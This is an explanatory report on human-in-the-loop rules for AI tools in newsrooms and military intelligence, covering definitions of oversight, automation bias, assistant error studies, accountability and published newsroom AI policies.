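# Human-in-the-loop requirements for AI tools in journalism and military intelligence

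## What a human in the loop is, and where AI enters reporting and intelligence work

A human-in-the-loop requirement is a rule that a person must check or decide before the output of an artificial intelligence (AI) system takes effect. News organisations apply such rules to machine-generated summaries, translations and headlines. Armed forces and intelligence agencies apply them to software that searches satellite images, summarises reports and proposes targets. The phrase is older than either use. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) cites a 1965 review for NASA, the US space agency, in which M. J. Pedelty divided control systems into closed loops that ran without a human and systems that included a human. "Loop" then had a fairly definite meaning, a cycle in which a machine measures something, adjusts, and measures again. Officials, editors and companies now use the word for almost any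 decision in which software plays a part, which causes much of the confusion about what these rules require.

### In, on and out of the loop

With a human in the loop, an AI output has no effect until a person approves it or acts on it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person monitors it and can intervene. With a human out of the loop, the system acts and no person can intervene in the individual case. This report calls the person who must check the AI's output, whether an editor or an intelligence analyst, the reviewer.

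| Arrangement | AI summary of a news article | Software that flags a vehicle in a satellite image |
|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | The summary waits in the publishing system until an editor approves it. | The flag waits in a queue until an analyst looks at the image and confirms, say, a missile launcher. |
| Human on the loop | The summary goes live with the article. An editor watches the page and can take it down. | The software marks the vehicle on a shared map. An analyst watches the map and can delete the mark. |
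| Human out of the loop | A chatbot summarises the article for a reader, and nobody at the newspaper sees the result. | The software marks the vehicle and steers a weapon towards it, and nobody is in a position to stop it. |

All of the arrangements in the table exist in practice. The BBC's At a Glance tool makes bullet-point summaries of its articles, and a journalist must approve AI-assisted stories before they are published, according to Bucy and Jalalian Ebrahimi (2026), in *AI is reshaping newsrooms, but not in the same way*. No editor checks an AI assistant's answer before the user reads it, and a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, which they also cite, found that such assistants misrepresented news content 45% of the time.

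The Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* gives the example of warships with the Aegis air-defence system. The commander chooses beforehand among programmes with different levels of autonomy, and the system fires within the chosen one, so the commander does not approve every interception. The evidence is thinner for weapons with nobody in the loop. Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* describes two cases from Ukraine in mid-2026. One rests on a drone developer's account of ten drones that kept attacking after losing their communications link. The other rests on a Russian drone in whose wreckage Ukrainian officers apparently found no antenna.

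The middle arrangement is the hardest to classify. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), an early call for a ban on autonomous weapons, used nearly the same three definitions, but it also classed a weapon as fully autonomous if the supervision was so limited that the human on the loop made no practical difference. That seems right. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, describes C-RAM, a gun system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds. An operator presses a button to authorise fire but has very little time in which to refuse. Long quiet periods also make supervision difficult. The Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term "Human on the Loop"* points out that people cannot actively supervise a largely autonomous machine for hours without the risk going up. Similarly, if a bad summary appears at three in the morning, an editor who "can take down" the summary is on the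 loop only if they are awake.

The US Department of Defense sorts weapons differently. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reported that the department's Directive 3000.09 counts a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can choose and attack targets without further operator input, even if an operator supervises it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* roughly matches semi-autonomous weapons to the human in the loop and operator-supervised weapons to the human on the loop.

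Which row of the table a system belongs in depends on how people use it as well as how it is built. Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator "on the loop", yet Just Security cites a 2023 interview in which the company's chief executive described the operator making the final call on each engagement. That description puts the drone in the first row. Similarly, a publishing system with an "approve" button can change rows, because an editor can switch the button off.

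### The making of a news story

A story goes through six stages, which overlap on busy days. Reporters gather interviews, documents, press releases, posts and data. They verify this material by finding a second source, checking the original document or putting an allegation to the person it concerns. Someone drafts the text. An editor checks it for accuracy, fairness and legal risk, and someone, often not the reporter, writes the headline. The outlet publishes the story. If an error comes to light, the outlet corrects the story and should tell readers it has done so.

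AI tools are now used at most of these stages. Bucy and Jalalian Ebrahimi compared the use of AI at Reuters, the BBC and *The Guardian*. They relied mainly on policy statements, guidelines and trial reports, so their comparison shows how the organisations say they use AI, which may differ from what their staff do with it.

At the gathering stage, *The Guardian* has let staff use generative AI (software that produces text or images) since March 2026 to transcribe audio and analyse parliamentary documents, with a senior editor's permission. Reuters runs one in-house tool, Lynx Insight, on live financial data and another, Fact Genie, on company press releases. At the drafting and editing stages, BBC Style Assist rewrites regional stories in the broadcaster's house style, which takes a person about half an hour. Headline suggestion is more contentious. During a strike in December 2024, *The Guardian*'s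 management allegedly used ChatGPT and Claude to suggest headlines and describe photographs, though it disputes the details. At the publication stage, AI is used for summaries, news alerts and translation, which the BBC uses to reach audiences in Poland, Hungary and Romania.

None of the tools just described does the reporter's work of finding out whether a claim is true. They are used before or after verification, but the early ones produce material that verification relies on. If a transcription tool drops a "not" from an interview, the reporter may copy the misquotation, the editor may approve it as clear and newsworthy, and the headline may repeat it, because everyone checked the story against the faulty transcript. A bad summary of a finished article is easier to catch because it can be compared with the article.

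### From a commander's question to a target

Military intelligence staffs describe their work as a cycle. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Intelligence, Counter-intelligence and Security Support to Joint Operations* sets out the four steps of British doctrine (direction, collection, processing and dissemination). The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2022) lists six steps in American doctrine, which adds evaluation and feedback at the end and separates processing from analysis. That separation is useful here because software can take over much of the processing while people still do the analysis.

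In the example of the vehicle in the satellite image, a commander wants to know whether missile launchers have moved into a valley. The staff turn that question into a task for a satellite, a step called tasking or direction. The satellite collects images, and processing turns the raw images into something usable. For an intercepted phone call, processing would mean transcribing and translating it. An analyst then judges whether the object is a launcher, a decoy or a fuel truck, and what its presence means. Dissemination delivers the finding to the people who need it, and they report back on whether it answered the question.

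Some of the intelligence is used for targeting. Intelligence staff may propose a person, object or place as a possible target, a step called target nomination that comes before legal review and approval. If an attack follows, they also assess the damage.

Image detection is the best-documented use of AI here. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which handles satellite imagery for the US government, runs a detection programme called Maven, and the related Maven Smart System brings such detections into targeting. In GovCIO Media's *NGA Eyes Multimodal AI in Next Phase of Geospatial Analysis*, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then the agency's director, explained that people label objects in images, the labelled images are used to build a model, and the model then produces detections from new images for analysts. In *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, NGA credits its own programme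 with directing analysts to abnormal or significant activity in near real time.

AI is also used later in the process for summarising and for data fusion, which combines reports from different sensors and sources about the same place or object. A source told CBS News, in *How the military is using AI in war*, that the US military mainly used Anthropic's model Claude to sift and summarise large numbers of intelligence reports and find patterns in them. In the same piece, the network's security analyst, Aaron McLean, described algorithms that build target packages, assign aircraft or other means of attack, and assess the damage. The Pentagon has more than 300 AI projects in all, according to a review by the US Government Accountability Office, the congressional watchdog, cited in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

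Most of the tools in both the reporting and intelligence chains are decision-support systems, which are software that sorts, summarises or recommends while a person formally decides. The term is usually used in the military debate, but it fits Lynx Insight about as well as it fits Maven.

### Which loop?

Whether a person is in the loop depends on the step in question. Providence's *How Much Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons Is Necessary* (2024) uses the example of the AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile in service since 1991. The pilot identifies a hostile aircraft and releases the missile, which then switches on its own radar, finds the aircraft and calculates its own course. The pilot is in the loop for the decision to fire, but nobody is in the loop for the interception. DiNapoli makes the same point with adaptive cruise control. A driver who decides when to turn it on is in the loop for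 driving the car, but on the loop for keeping the distance to the car in front.

James Baker, whom DiNapoli quotes, even argues that a human is always in the loop because a human wrote the code and chose to deploy the system, in which case the phrase would not exclude any system.

In mid-2025, for example, Whitworth said the NGA was putting a standard notice on some intelligence products to tell readers that the contents had "not been touched by human hands", as Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’* reported. No human is in the loop when such a product is made, but a commander who reads it before deciding anything is in the loop for the decision. An official asked about human involvement in making the product could truthfully answer that a human is in the loop for the decision.

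This is also why a statement like retired Admiral Mark Montgomery's to CBS News is hard to assess. He said that the US military was processing roughly a thousand potential targets a day in its 2026 campaign against Iran, and that "a human is still in the loop". The human might be an analyst who examines each image, a lawyer who reads each file, or an officer who signs a list, and these are very different safeguards.

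Providence found one commitment to a "human in the loop" in US defence strategy and policy, in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which covers only nuclear weapons. The phrase is not general Pentagon policy, although officials often talk as if it were. For other weapons, Directive 3000.09 calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) describes the directive as mandating human involvement in all operational engagements of AI-based systems. That is hard to reconcile with the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon, unless involvement includes designing the system or authorising its use. In 2026 the White House ordered a review of the directive within 90 days, according to Just Security, so the wording may change.

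A person may approve the last step after software has chosen what that person sees. In MeriTalk's *NGA Official Details AI Blueprint to Operationalize AI Across Agency*, Rear Admiral Michael Baker of the NGA says that computer vision runs over the imagery first and helps the analyst "to know which images to look at". In a hypothetical set of 10,000 images containing 20 launchers, the software flags 100 images, 15 of which show one launcher each. An analyst who examines every flagged image and makes no mistakes will discard 85 false alarms and report 15 launchers. The other five are in images that nobody opened. Final review can remove false alarms, but it cannot recover launchers the software missed unless somebody also checks a sample of the unflagged images.

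Newsrooms have the same gap. A reporter can confirm that every sentence in an AI summary of a 400-page parliamentary report is correct and still miss the real story because the summary left out the paragraph containing it. Annett and Giordano call this ranking, framing and narrowing of information a constraint on independent judgement, even where the human keeps full authority to decide. At the NGA, analysts' observations also go back into the AI systems to improve later analysis, so a model could learn to repeat a mistake that an analyst lets through.

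Reviewers also let through errors that are in plain view. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence, or to stop looking for such evidence. Gwanhoo Lee, a professor of information technology at American University, told Medill on the Hill that operators may put too much trust in algorithmic outputs. Annett and Giordano suggest that users question a system less because it performs quickly and consistently. They offer no measurements, but researchers have tested automation bias in experiments. The bias would make a good tool riskier to supervise than a poor one in at least one respect, because a reviewer who has seen 200 correct flags in a row has little reason to look hard at the next.

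### What the two trades share, and where they differ

Journalists and intelligence analysts both work from evidence that may be incomplete, mistaken or planted. According to the Congressional Research Service, under American doctrine, intelligence staff should confirm earlier analysis by several methods to guard against enemy deception. Reporters look for a second source for much the same reason.

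Both also work under time pressure. Reuters can publish some financial alerts in six to eight seconds, and it requires its journalists to verify AI-generated claims before publication. If the check has to fit within those seconds, a journalist can do little more than compare one figure with one line of a press release. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that Whitworth described a vision for Army units to make 1,000 decisions an hour to choose or dismiss targets, or one every 3.6 seconds. A team of twenty sharing the work equally, without breaks, would have 72 seconds for each decision.

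In both journalism and military intelligence, somebody has to answer for the result. *The Guardian* says in a statement quoted by Bucy and Jalalian Ebrahimi that its journalists are always accountable for the journalism they create. Under Directive 3000.09, those who authorise or employ an autonomous weapon remain responsible for complying with the law of war. Responsibility is less settled in cases between these two. Maddie Brown, who manages AI projects for a defence contractor, asked Medill on the Hill whether an error falls on the person who approves the process, the AI system or the team that delivered it.

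The first large difference between journalism and intelligence work is secrecy. Thousands of readers can spot errors in a published story, and traders notice a wrong number on a financial wire almost at once. Bucy and Jalalian Ebrahimi add that errors in political or investigative reporting may take months or years to be discovered. An intelligence report is read only by a small group with security clearances, and the people it describes will normally never see it. Annett and Giordano warn that even the results of a strike may reach the commander through the same data systems that informed the decision, so the results can seem to confirm a mistaken assessment.

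Mistakes also differ in whether anyone can undo them. A news outlet can correct a story, although some readers will have seen only the first version and a damaged reputation may stay damaged. A strike on the wrong house is irreversible, but much intelligence work never leads to a strike, and an analyst who wrongly marks a vehicle on a map can delete the mark the next morning. Until somebody nominates that vehicle as a target, the analyst's error is closer to a reporting error than to a mistaken strike.

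## Why editors and commanders insist on a human decision

Editors and officers give four main reasons for insisting on a human decision. AI outputs contain errors that a competent person can find. Somebody must answer for the result, and software cannot. Some decisions need judgement about context, law or the public interest. Readers, courts and allies will not accept the result without a human decision. Each reason requires something different from the reviewer, though people often conflate them. An arrangement that satisfies one can completely fail to satisfy the others.

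### Errors that a person can find

The argument from errors assumes that the software makes mistakes, that a competent person can recognise them, and that this person gets the chance to do so before a mistake causes harm.

The best-known evidence that AI gets news wrong is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which Bucy and Jalalian Ebrahimi cite. The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, published it. Twenty-two public broadcasters from 18 countries, working in 14 languages, put 30 real audience questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in late May and early June 2025. In each prompt, they asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. Journalists then rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, separation of opinion from fact, and editorialising (adding a slant that was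 not in the source).

They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers and a problem of some size in 81%. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31%, and included links that did not support the claim and answers with no source. Significant accuracy problems affected 20% of answers, so the 45% includes many answers whose significant problems were of other kinds. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of sourcing, compared with 37% for Copilot, 36% for ChatGPT and 30% for Perplexity.

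The study tested assistants that the public uses, and its error rates do not carry over to newsroom tools. An assistant has to find sources, whereas a tool that summarises one finished article is given its source. There seems to have been no later round, so the figures describe the free assistants of mid-2025. On the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with significant problems had already fallen from 51% in the BBC's first round, published in February 2025, to 37% in this one. The broadcasters also have a stake in the results, since they want more control over how AI companies use their content.

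The study gives some support to the second premise too, because journalists did find these errors. Some were easy to spot. DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, the German broadcaster's summary of the results, mentions an answer that named Jens Stoltenberg as head of NATO after Mark Rutte had taken over, which any foreign editor would notice at once. In another answer, Gemini added words to a quotation from a Radio France programme, and a reviewer could discover that only by checking the transcript. The evaluators also knew they were looking for errors and had a list of what to look for, and an editor on a night shift may have neither advantage.

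Military reviewers also face some errors that are visible in the output and others that are not. In a 2026 opinion piece for The Cipher Brief, a national-security website, a contributor wrote that someone reviewing an AI-generated target list during a fast operation can check whether the targets look like the kind they would expect and catch mistakes that no human would make. They cannot verify the reasoning, because they have no time to go through the intelligence behind it. If an old database still lists a clinic as a barracks, for example, the clinic will look like an ordinary target and the reviewer will approve it. Gary Corn, a former legal adviser to the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, similarly told CNN's Sean Lyngaas in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* that an AI system is "only as good as the data it can draw on".

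Even when a person could find the errors, looking for them takes time. Felix Simon, who studies AI and news at the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism in Oxford, argues in *Neither humans-in-the-loop nor transparency labels will save the news media* that requiring a person to validate every output undercuts the reason for using AI, which he describes as "minimising human touch points".

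The BBC's Style Assist replaces about half an hour of manual rewriting per story. If checking the AI's version takes ten minutes, an editor can handle three stories in the time that one used to take. Faster software would not increase that number, because checking sets the limit, but tripling an editor's output is still worthwhile. Simon's objection is stronger where checking takes as long as doing the work, as it does when a reviewer looks for omissions in the summary of a long report.

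Managers can get around the limit by shortening the check. At one minute per story, the editor passes thirty stories in half an hour but no longer has time to compare them with the originals. This is nominal review, or approval without a check that could have revealed an error. Simon expects some of it wherever journalists are tired or short of time. Editors can also check selectively, for example by reading every court story but only one weather bulletin in ten. Simon accepts that oversight can vary in this way but thinks the tension remains. It does, because nobody looks at the other nine bulletins before publication.

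The Cipher Brief's contributor presents the same worry as a dilemma: redoing the AI's work defeats much of the purpose of using the AI, but not redoing it defeats much of the purpose of having a reviewer. This oversimplifies a little, because an analyst can examine 100 flagged images without redoing the search through 10,000. The contributor also agrees that in some workflows people do catch errors the AI missed.

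An organisation can also hire more reviewers. Retired General Michael Kurilla, who oversaw the US bombing campaign against Iran in 2025, described a system that could handle more than a thousand targets a day. According to Lyngaas, the extra data also required more people to review and approve potential targets. If each review took one person thirty minutes, a thousand reviews would take 500 hours, or about 63 people working eight-hour shifts. An army can find that many people, but it is harder to find enough who know the area and can read the intelligence.

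Lauren Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, an essay published by the University of Pennsylvania's global affairs centre, Perry World House, disputes the idea that a reviewer's presence makes a system safer. She argues that, because of automation bias, the human in the loop creates "a false sense of security". A person who intervenes can also make things worse. Pilots of the US Navy's F/A-18 keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch because the flight computer sets the correct angle and manual corrections make a crash more likely. The flight manual tells them to try to stay "out of the loop" while closely monitoring the launch, a role this report calls "on the loop".

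Human review is most likely to add more errors than it removes when the software is good. If ten of 1,000 AI translations contain an error, a reviewer might fix eight of them but introduce errors into 1% of the 990 sound translations. The review would then remove eight errors and add about ten. If 200 of the translations were faulty, a reviewer working at the same rates would remove 160 errors and add eight.

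Kahn wants armed forces to test systems with their users, train those users and write doctrine that accounts for automation bias. She thinks they are well placed to do this because they control who operates their equipment. Her objection therefore applies to rules that merely require someone to be present, not to human involvement itself. Experiments have to settle how well a trained reviewer with enough time would do.

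### Someone who can answer for the result

When a newspaper libels somebody or a bomb hits the wrong house, the people harmed can demand an explanation, and someone may lose their job or face a court. Nobody can dismiss or prosecute a language model. The argument from accountability is that a person therefore has to take responsibility for what it produces.

According to Simon, the German tabloid *Express* publishes mostly AI-generated articles under the byline Klara Indernach, whose initials match the German abbreviation for AI. A notice below each article names the responsible editor and states that the editorial team has edited and checked the text. A Pentagon official similarly told Lyngaas that responsibility for the lawful use of an AI tool lies with the human operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself".

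That official was talking about who is accountable, whereas US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was talking about who makes decisions when he told a Senate committee, "We follow the law and humans make decisions." The argument from accountability supports the official's statement but not necessarily Hegseth's, because it shows that a person must be answerable, not that this person must examine every output. Kahn notes that militaries already have rules for assigning responsibility when a ship runs aground. A captain can be answerable even if they were asleep when it happened.

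At a government symposium in February 2024, Craig Martell, then the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, asked whether there would always be a human in the loop for every autonomous decision and answered, "I don't think that's possible anymore." He also told The Washington Times (2024) that there would always be "a responsible party who understands the boundaries of the technology" and who takes responsibility for deploying it. On this view, a commander can be fully accountable for a system that acts with a human on the loop or without one.

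Whether Martell was right about what is possible depends on how quickly the task must be done. Computer security probably supports him best. The Cipher Brief's contributor cites the Zero Day Clock, an industry tracker of the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first observed attack that uses it. That time fell below a year around 2021 and below a day in 2026, and the tracker's projection for 2028 is one minute. An engineer who needs an hour to review an AI-written repair can do so if there is a day before the first attack, but not if there is only a minute. Many intelligence assessments, and nearly all feature articles, have no such deadline. Martell's statement is a reason not to require human review in every case, but it is not a reason to drop review where there is time for it.

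His replacement for the rule also has a weakness, because the responsible party may not have been able to influence the result. The Cipher Brief's contributor thinks it is incoherent to hold operators solely responsible when they approve decisions faster than they can evaluate them. Responsibility then shifts towards the developers and testers, the commanders who set the system's limits, and the officials who approved it.

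A person can be formally responsible for a decision without understanding it, as in an arrangement at Microsoft that ProPublica reported in 2025. Pentagon rules restricted foreign nationals' access to sensitive systems, so Microsoft had "digital escorts" in the United States formally carry out changes to government cloud systems for engineers in China. The escorts were less skilled than the engineers and often did not understand the changes they were making. No AI was involved, but an American was accountable on paper for each change.

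Holding a named person accountable is therefore fair only if that person had the authority to prevent the outcome and enough knowledge to see that it might happen. Martell's responsible party could meet that standard through training and testing before the system is switched on. An editor-in-chief who has studied a translation tool's failures and approved it for sports results could also meet it without reading any of the translations.

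### Decisions that the facts do not settle

According to the argument from judgement, a person must make decisions that depend on values or on applying law to particular circumstances, because software either cannot make them well or should not be allowed to make them. For example, an editor deciding whether to name a 17-year-old suspect or report a minister's illness has to weigh the harm to a person against the value to readers. Editors cannot look up the answer in any document, and two good editors may disagree.

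The EBU and BBC study offers some evidence that assistants do worse on such questions. Journalists found significant problems other than sourcing in 48% of answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" and 40% of answers to "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?", but in only 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. However, they also found such problems in 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake, a plain question of fact. The toll kept changing, so part of the pattern reflects how quickly a story changes.

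A clearer example is Gemini's answer when Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute. Gemini drew on a satirical segment and repeated one of its lewd jokes. A French editor would have known the segment was comedy and left it out. This kind of judgement about context looks much easier for software to acquire than judgement about the public interest.

The military counterpart is weighing civilian harm. The law of armed conflict makes commanders responsible for keeping civilian casualties as low as feasible. Lyngaas writes that software is not ready to decide how much harm is acceptable, and that experts say people should never hand it that decision. The first objection lapses once the software is good enough. The second does not depend on the software's quality, but whoever holds it has to explain why a worse human decision would be better than a good automated one. One possible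 answer is that the decision to kill someone should be made by a person who can understand what it means, though not everyone will accept this.

People can also exercise judgement in advance. A commander could set a limit on expected civilian casualties and let the software apply it, much as the captain of an Aegis ship chooses a programme before an attack. A newspaper could bar its software from naming anyone under 18. Such rules express human judgement and work when cases resemble those their authors had in mind, but they work badly if a wedding party arrives in the courtyard next to the target or the 17-year-old is already famous. Somebody then has to notice that the case is unusual and have the power to stop the process.

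Under this argument, the reviewer needs different qualities from one who checks for errors. A commander who cannot read a satellite image may still be the right person to decide that an attack is not worth the risk to people nearby, provided the commander knows they are there. Above all, the reviewer must still be free to choose. An editor who sees an AI-written story two minutes before the deadline, with nothing else to fill the page, can correct its spelling but can hardly decide whether the paper should run it.

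### Whether readers, courts and allies accept the result

Even correct AI output may be of little use if nobody will rely on it. Defenders of human review argue that readers will distrust news that no journalist has checked, that courts will not excuse an editor or officer who relied on a machine alone, and that allies will hesitate to act on intelligence that no person has reviewed.

Surveys show that readers are more comfortable with news made by journalists than with news made by AI. YouGov questioned 18,921 people in nine countries between 14 August and 28 September 2026 for the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026). According to ECO's *Só 8% das pessoas usam IA para notícias* (2026), a Portuguese account of the results, 12% were comfortable with news made entirely by AI and 67% with news made entirely by a journalist. In the six countries surveyed since 2024,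 comfort with entirely human-made news rose from 58% to 64% over two years, while comfort with entirely AI-made news stayed between 12% and 14%. Young people were more open to AI (22% of those aged 18 to 24, compared with 7% of those over 55), but the two groups were equally comfortable with journalists. In Britain, 56% of adults said they trust an AI-written story less than a human-written one, according to Ofcom's *One in five Brits using AI to keep up with news* (2026).

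Only 19% of respondents in the Reuters Institute survey were comfortable with news made mostly by AI with some human oversight, seven points more than with news made entirely by AI. The share rose to 45% for news made mostly by a journalist with some help from AI. Respondents therefore appear to want a journalist to make the news, and having someone check an AI's version satisfies few of them. However, "some human oversight" is vague, and some respondents may have imagined only a quick glance.

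The answers also depend on the task. In the Reuters Institute's *Gen AI and News Report 2025*, which covered six countries, 55% of respondents were comfortable with spelling and grammar being corrected mostly by AI with some human oversight. Under the same conditions, 53% were comfortable with translation, 41% with headlines, 33% with writing the article and 19% with an artificial presenter. Audiences are therefore much more likely to accept AI translations checked by an editor than AI-written articles checked by one.

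Review can reassure readers only if they believe it takes place. In 2025, 33% thought journalists routinely checked AI output before publication, according to Reporterzy.info's *Journalism in the age of AI*. The figure was 44% in Argentina, 42% in Japan and 25% in the United Kingdom. In the same survey, 51% thought news media used generative AI always or often, so many people seem to think that newsrooms use AI regularly but don't routinely check its output. Simon, who cites the one-third finding, concludes that human review and labels may play only a minor role in trust, which also depends on things like partisanship and people's general view of the media.

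*AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) reports that weekly use of AI for news grew from 3% in 2024 to 9% in 2026 across the six countries. Across all nine countries, 72% of those users trusted the answers, which no editor had checked. These users are still a small minority who chose the tools, and people may expect more from a newspaper than from a chatbot. Publishers have reason to worry even about errors made by someone else's software. Separate BBC research, cited in the EBU and BBC study, found that 42% of adults would trust the original news source less if an AI summary of its news contained errors.

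There is much less evidence for the military version. In the Reuters Institute's 2025 survey, more people expected AI to improve their dealings with the military than to worsen them, while the reverse was true for news media. The question did not mention weapons, so the answers are weak evidence of whether the public would accept automated targeting. Hegseth's assurance to the Senate at least suggests that the Pentagon thinks politicians want to hear that a person decides. Some Democrats in Congress have also asked whether AI contributed to a US strike on an Iranian school in February 2026, but the answer remains unclear.

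Corn told Lyngaas that investigators looking into such a strike would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on any AI system behind it. A signature would be weak evidence of that, because they would want to know what the officer saw, where the information came from and what else the officer could have checked. As for allies, Kahn points out that an international declaration on the responsible military use of AI and the draft text of a United Nations expert group both refer to automation bias. Governments have begun to discuss whether human judgement works in practice, but neither document shows that an ally would refuse intelligence because nobody had reviewed it.

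### What each argument asks of the reviewer

The table gives the least that would satisfy each argument by itself.

| Argument | What the person needs | In a newsroom | In intelligence or targeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding errors | Time, skill and the underlying evidence | An editor compares the summary with the original article. | An analyst opens the image and checks its date and location. |
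| Accountability | A name, authority over the tool and knowledge of its limits | A senior editor approves the tool for certain stories. | A commander authorises the system for a certain area and period. |
| Judgement | The relevant facts and a real power to refuse | An editor can drop the story. | A commander can call off the attack. |
| Acceptance | A check that outsiders know about and believe | The outlet tells readers who checked the story and how. | A record shows an investigator what the officer examined. |

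Only the first row always requires a person to look at each output. The approvals in the second row can come months before the output, which is why Martell could give up on having a human in every loop and still promise accountability.

Suppose an editor approves 40 AI summaries in the last ten minutes of a shift, or one every 15 seconds. The outlet knows whom to blame if a summary is wrong, and it can truthfully tell readers that an editor approved each one. But the editor has had no time to open the original articles and probably no time to consider whether any summary is unfair to the person it describes. If the outlet requires this approval to prevent errors, the requirement is failing.

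The Cipher Brief's contributor sees two honest responses to such a situation. The organisation can slow the system down or narrow its scope until a person can really review the output, or it can admit that the decision is effectively automatic and design its controls accordingly. For the editor, the first option might mean summarising only ten articles and spending a minute on each. The second would mean testing the tool before use, keeping it away from court reports and telling readers that nobody has checked the summaries.

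## Human review before publication in newsrooms

News organisations with written AI rules mostly agree that a person has to check AI output before readers see it. They disagree more about which uses to allow, and few explain what the person checking should do.

### What the written rules require

The Associated Press (AP), an American news agency, has widened its rules as it has found more uses for AI. In 2023 AP let staff experiment with ChatGPT but not use it to create publishable content, and told them to treat anything from a generative tool as "unvetted source material". The instruction is practical because journalists already know how to treat such material. A reporter who receives an anonymous tip looks for a document or a second source before publishing it.

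The Associated Press's *Updates to Generative AI Standards* later added three experiments, each with its own reviewer. An AP journalist edits AI summaries of finished stories, an editor reviews suggested headlines, and a member of the Spanish-language translation staff edits translations into Spanish. Each reviewer can compare the output with the original AP story.

By July 2026 AP also allowed AI for early-stage research, transcription, document summaries and search optimisation, according to MediaPost's *AP Revises Its AI Newsroom Guidelines* (2026), a short summary of a Digwatch report. A journalist must review all outputs, and AI cannot replace original reporting, source verification, fact-checking or editorial judgement. Some outputs are much harder to review than others. A reporter can check a transcript by playing the recording. If they ask an AI tool which hospitals in Ohio have closed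 their maternity wards, there is no original to compare the answer with, so checking it properly means doing the research.

A rule about "all outputs" also covers software that journalists may not think of as AI. Quanta Magazine's *AI Editorial Policy* (2026) points out that transcription, captioning and translation services use the same technology as chatbots, as do many image-editing tools.

The BBC makes one person answerable for the AI tool and another for the story. *Section 3*, the accuracy chapter of the BBC's editorial guidelines (here in an unofficial copy), requires a senior editorial figure to be accountable for deploying any AI and for its continuing use. That person should ask the Editorial Policy team for advice before deployment. A journalist then approves each AI-assisted story. The BBC's *Guidance* (2025) on AI, also in an unofficial copy, applies the editorial guidelines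 to distributing content as well as creating it. IBC reported BBC executive Rhodri Talfan Davies as saying that AI sped up most of the work in the broadcaster's pilots but did not remove the need for human oversight "given the risk of error".

*The Guardian* used to bar generative AI from making text or images for direct publication, except in specific, exceptional circumstances. *As AI reshapes newsrooms, leading media outlets are charting different paths* (2026), another printing of Bucy and Jalalian Ebrahimi's article, reports that rules from March 2026 replaced this near-ban. Staff now need a senior editor's permission to use a tool, the tool must meet the paper's editorial standards, and a person must oversee its use. Permission only controls which tools staff use, so the paper relies on human oversight to catch errors in their output. *The Guardian* has also made AI training compulsory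 and promised footnotes on significant uses, according to *The Guardian updates its AI policies around training, trust and in-house tools*, a trade report with a closing note that an AI assistant drafted it and a human edited it.

*The New York Times* has a much stricter rule for freelancers. Futurism's *New York Times Issues Stern Warning About AI Use* quotes an email the paper sent them after it had printed several pieces containing AI material. The email tells freelancers not to submit anything that generative AI has produced, modified or enhanced, and not to put their submissions into such tools. They may use AI for "high-level" brainstorming. The paper's own journalists have separate guidelines and approved tools. The ban should leave editors with no AI output from freelancers to check, but they still have to notice when a freelancer has broken it, and a polished paragraph may show no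 sign of how it was written.

| Organisation | Uses it allows | Human check |
|---|---|---|
| AP, July 2026 | Early research, translation, transcription, summaries, headlines, help with language | A journalist reviews all outputs. |
| BBC | Summaries, editing, translation | A journalist approves each AI-assisted story. A senior editorial figure answers for the tool. |
| Reuters | Work on financial data and press releases, among others | Journalists verify all AI-generated content before publication. |
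| *The Guardian*, March 2026 | Image descriptions, document analysis, transcription | A senior editor gives permission and a person oversees the use. |
| *The New York Times*, freelancers only | High-level brainstorming | Freelancers may not submit AI material, so there is none to review. |

The table shows fairly clearly who does the checking but gives almost no detail on how. This seems typical. *Newsroom Policies for AI in Journalism* (2026), a research review by the Center for News, Technology & Innovation (CNTI), found that newsroom policies commonly call for humans to supervise AI tools and verify their outputs, but that few turn these priorities into concrete steps or include clear ways of overseeing them. Some policies refer to "proper" or "appropriate" uses without defining either word. The finding is based on three peer-reviewed papers, which together covered 97 policies from the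 European Union, Latin America and 22 individual countries. CNTI warns that newsrooms may have updated their policies since then.

The missing steps matter because very different checks can satisfy the same rule. If a journalist must review every AI summary, an editor can comply by checking only the spelling or by comparing each sentence with the article. A more useful rule would specify which document to compare the summary with and what to do if there isn't time. AP's rule for Spanish translations partly does this, since it requires a reviewer with the right skill and the text to compare the translation with is obvious.

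In the experience of Claudia Báez, a member of CNTI's working group, when policies are not put into practice in Latin American newsrooms, journalists often use personal AI accounts without oversight, and the human in the loop survives "as a concept rather than as a practical safety measure". Editors cannot give AI output special scrutiny if they do not know that it came from AI. Báez is more hopeful about a tool at the Mexican news outlet La Silla Rota that answers journalists' questions about when they may use AI. The tool would help journalists know what is allowed, but they would still have to check the AI output.

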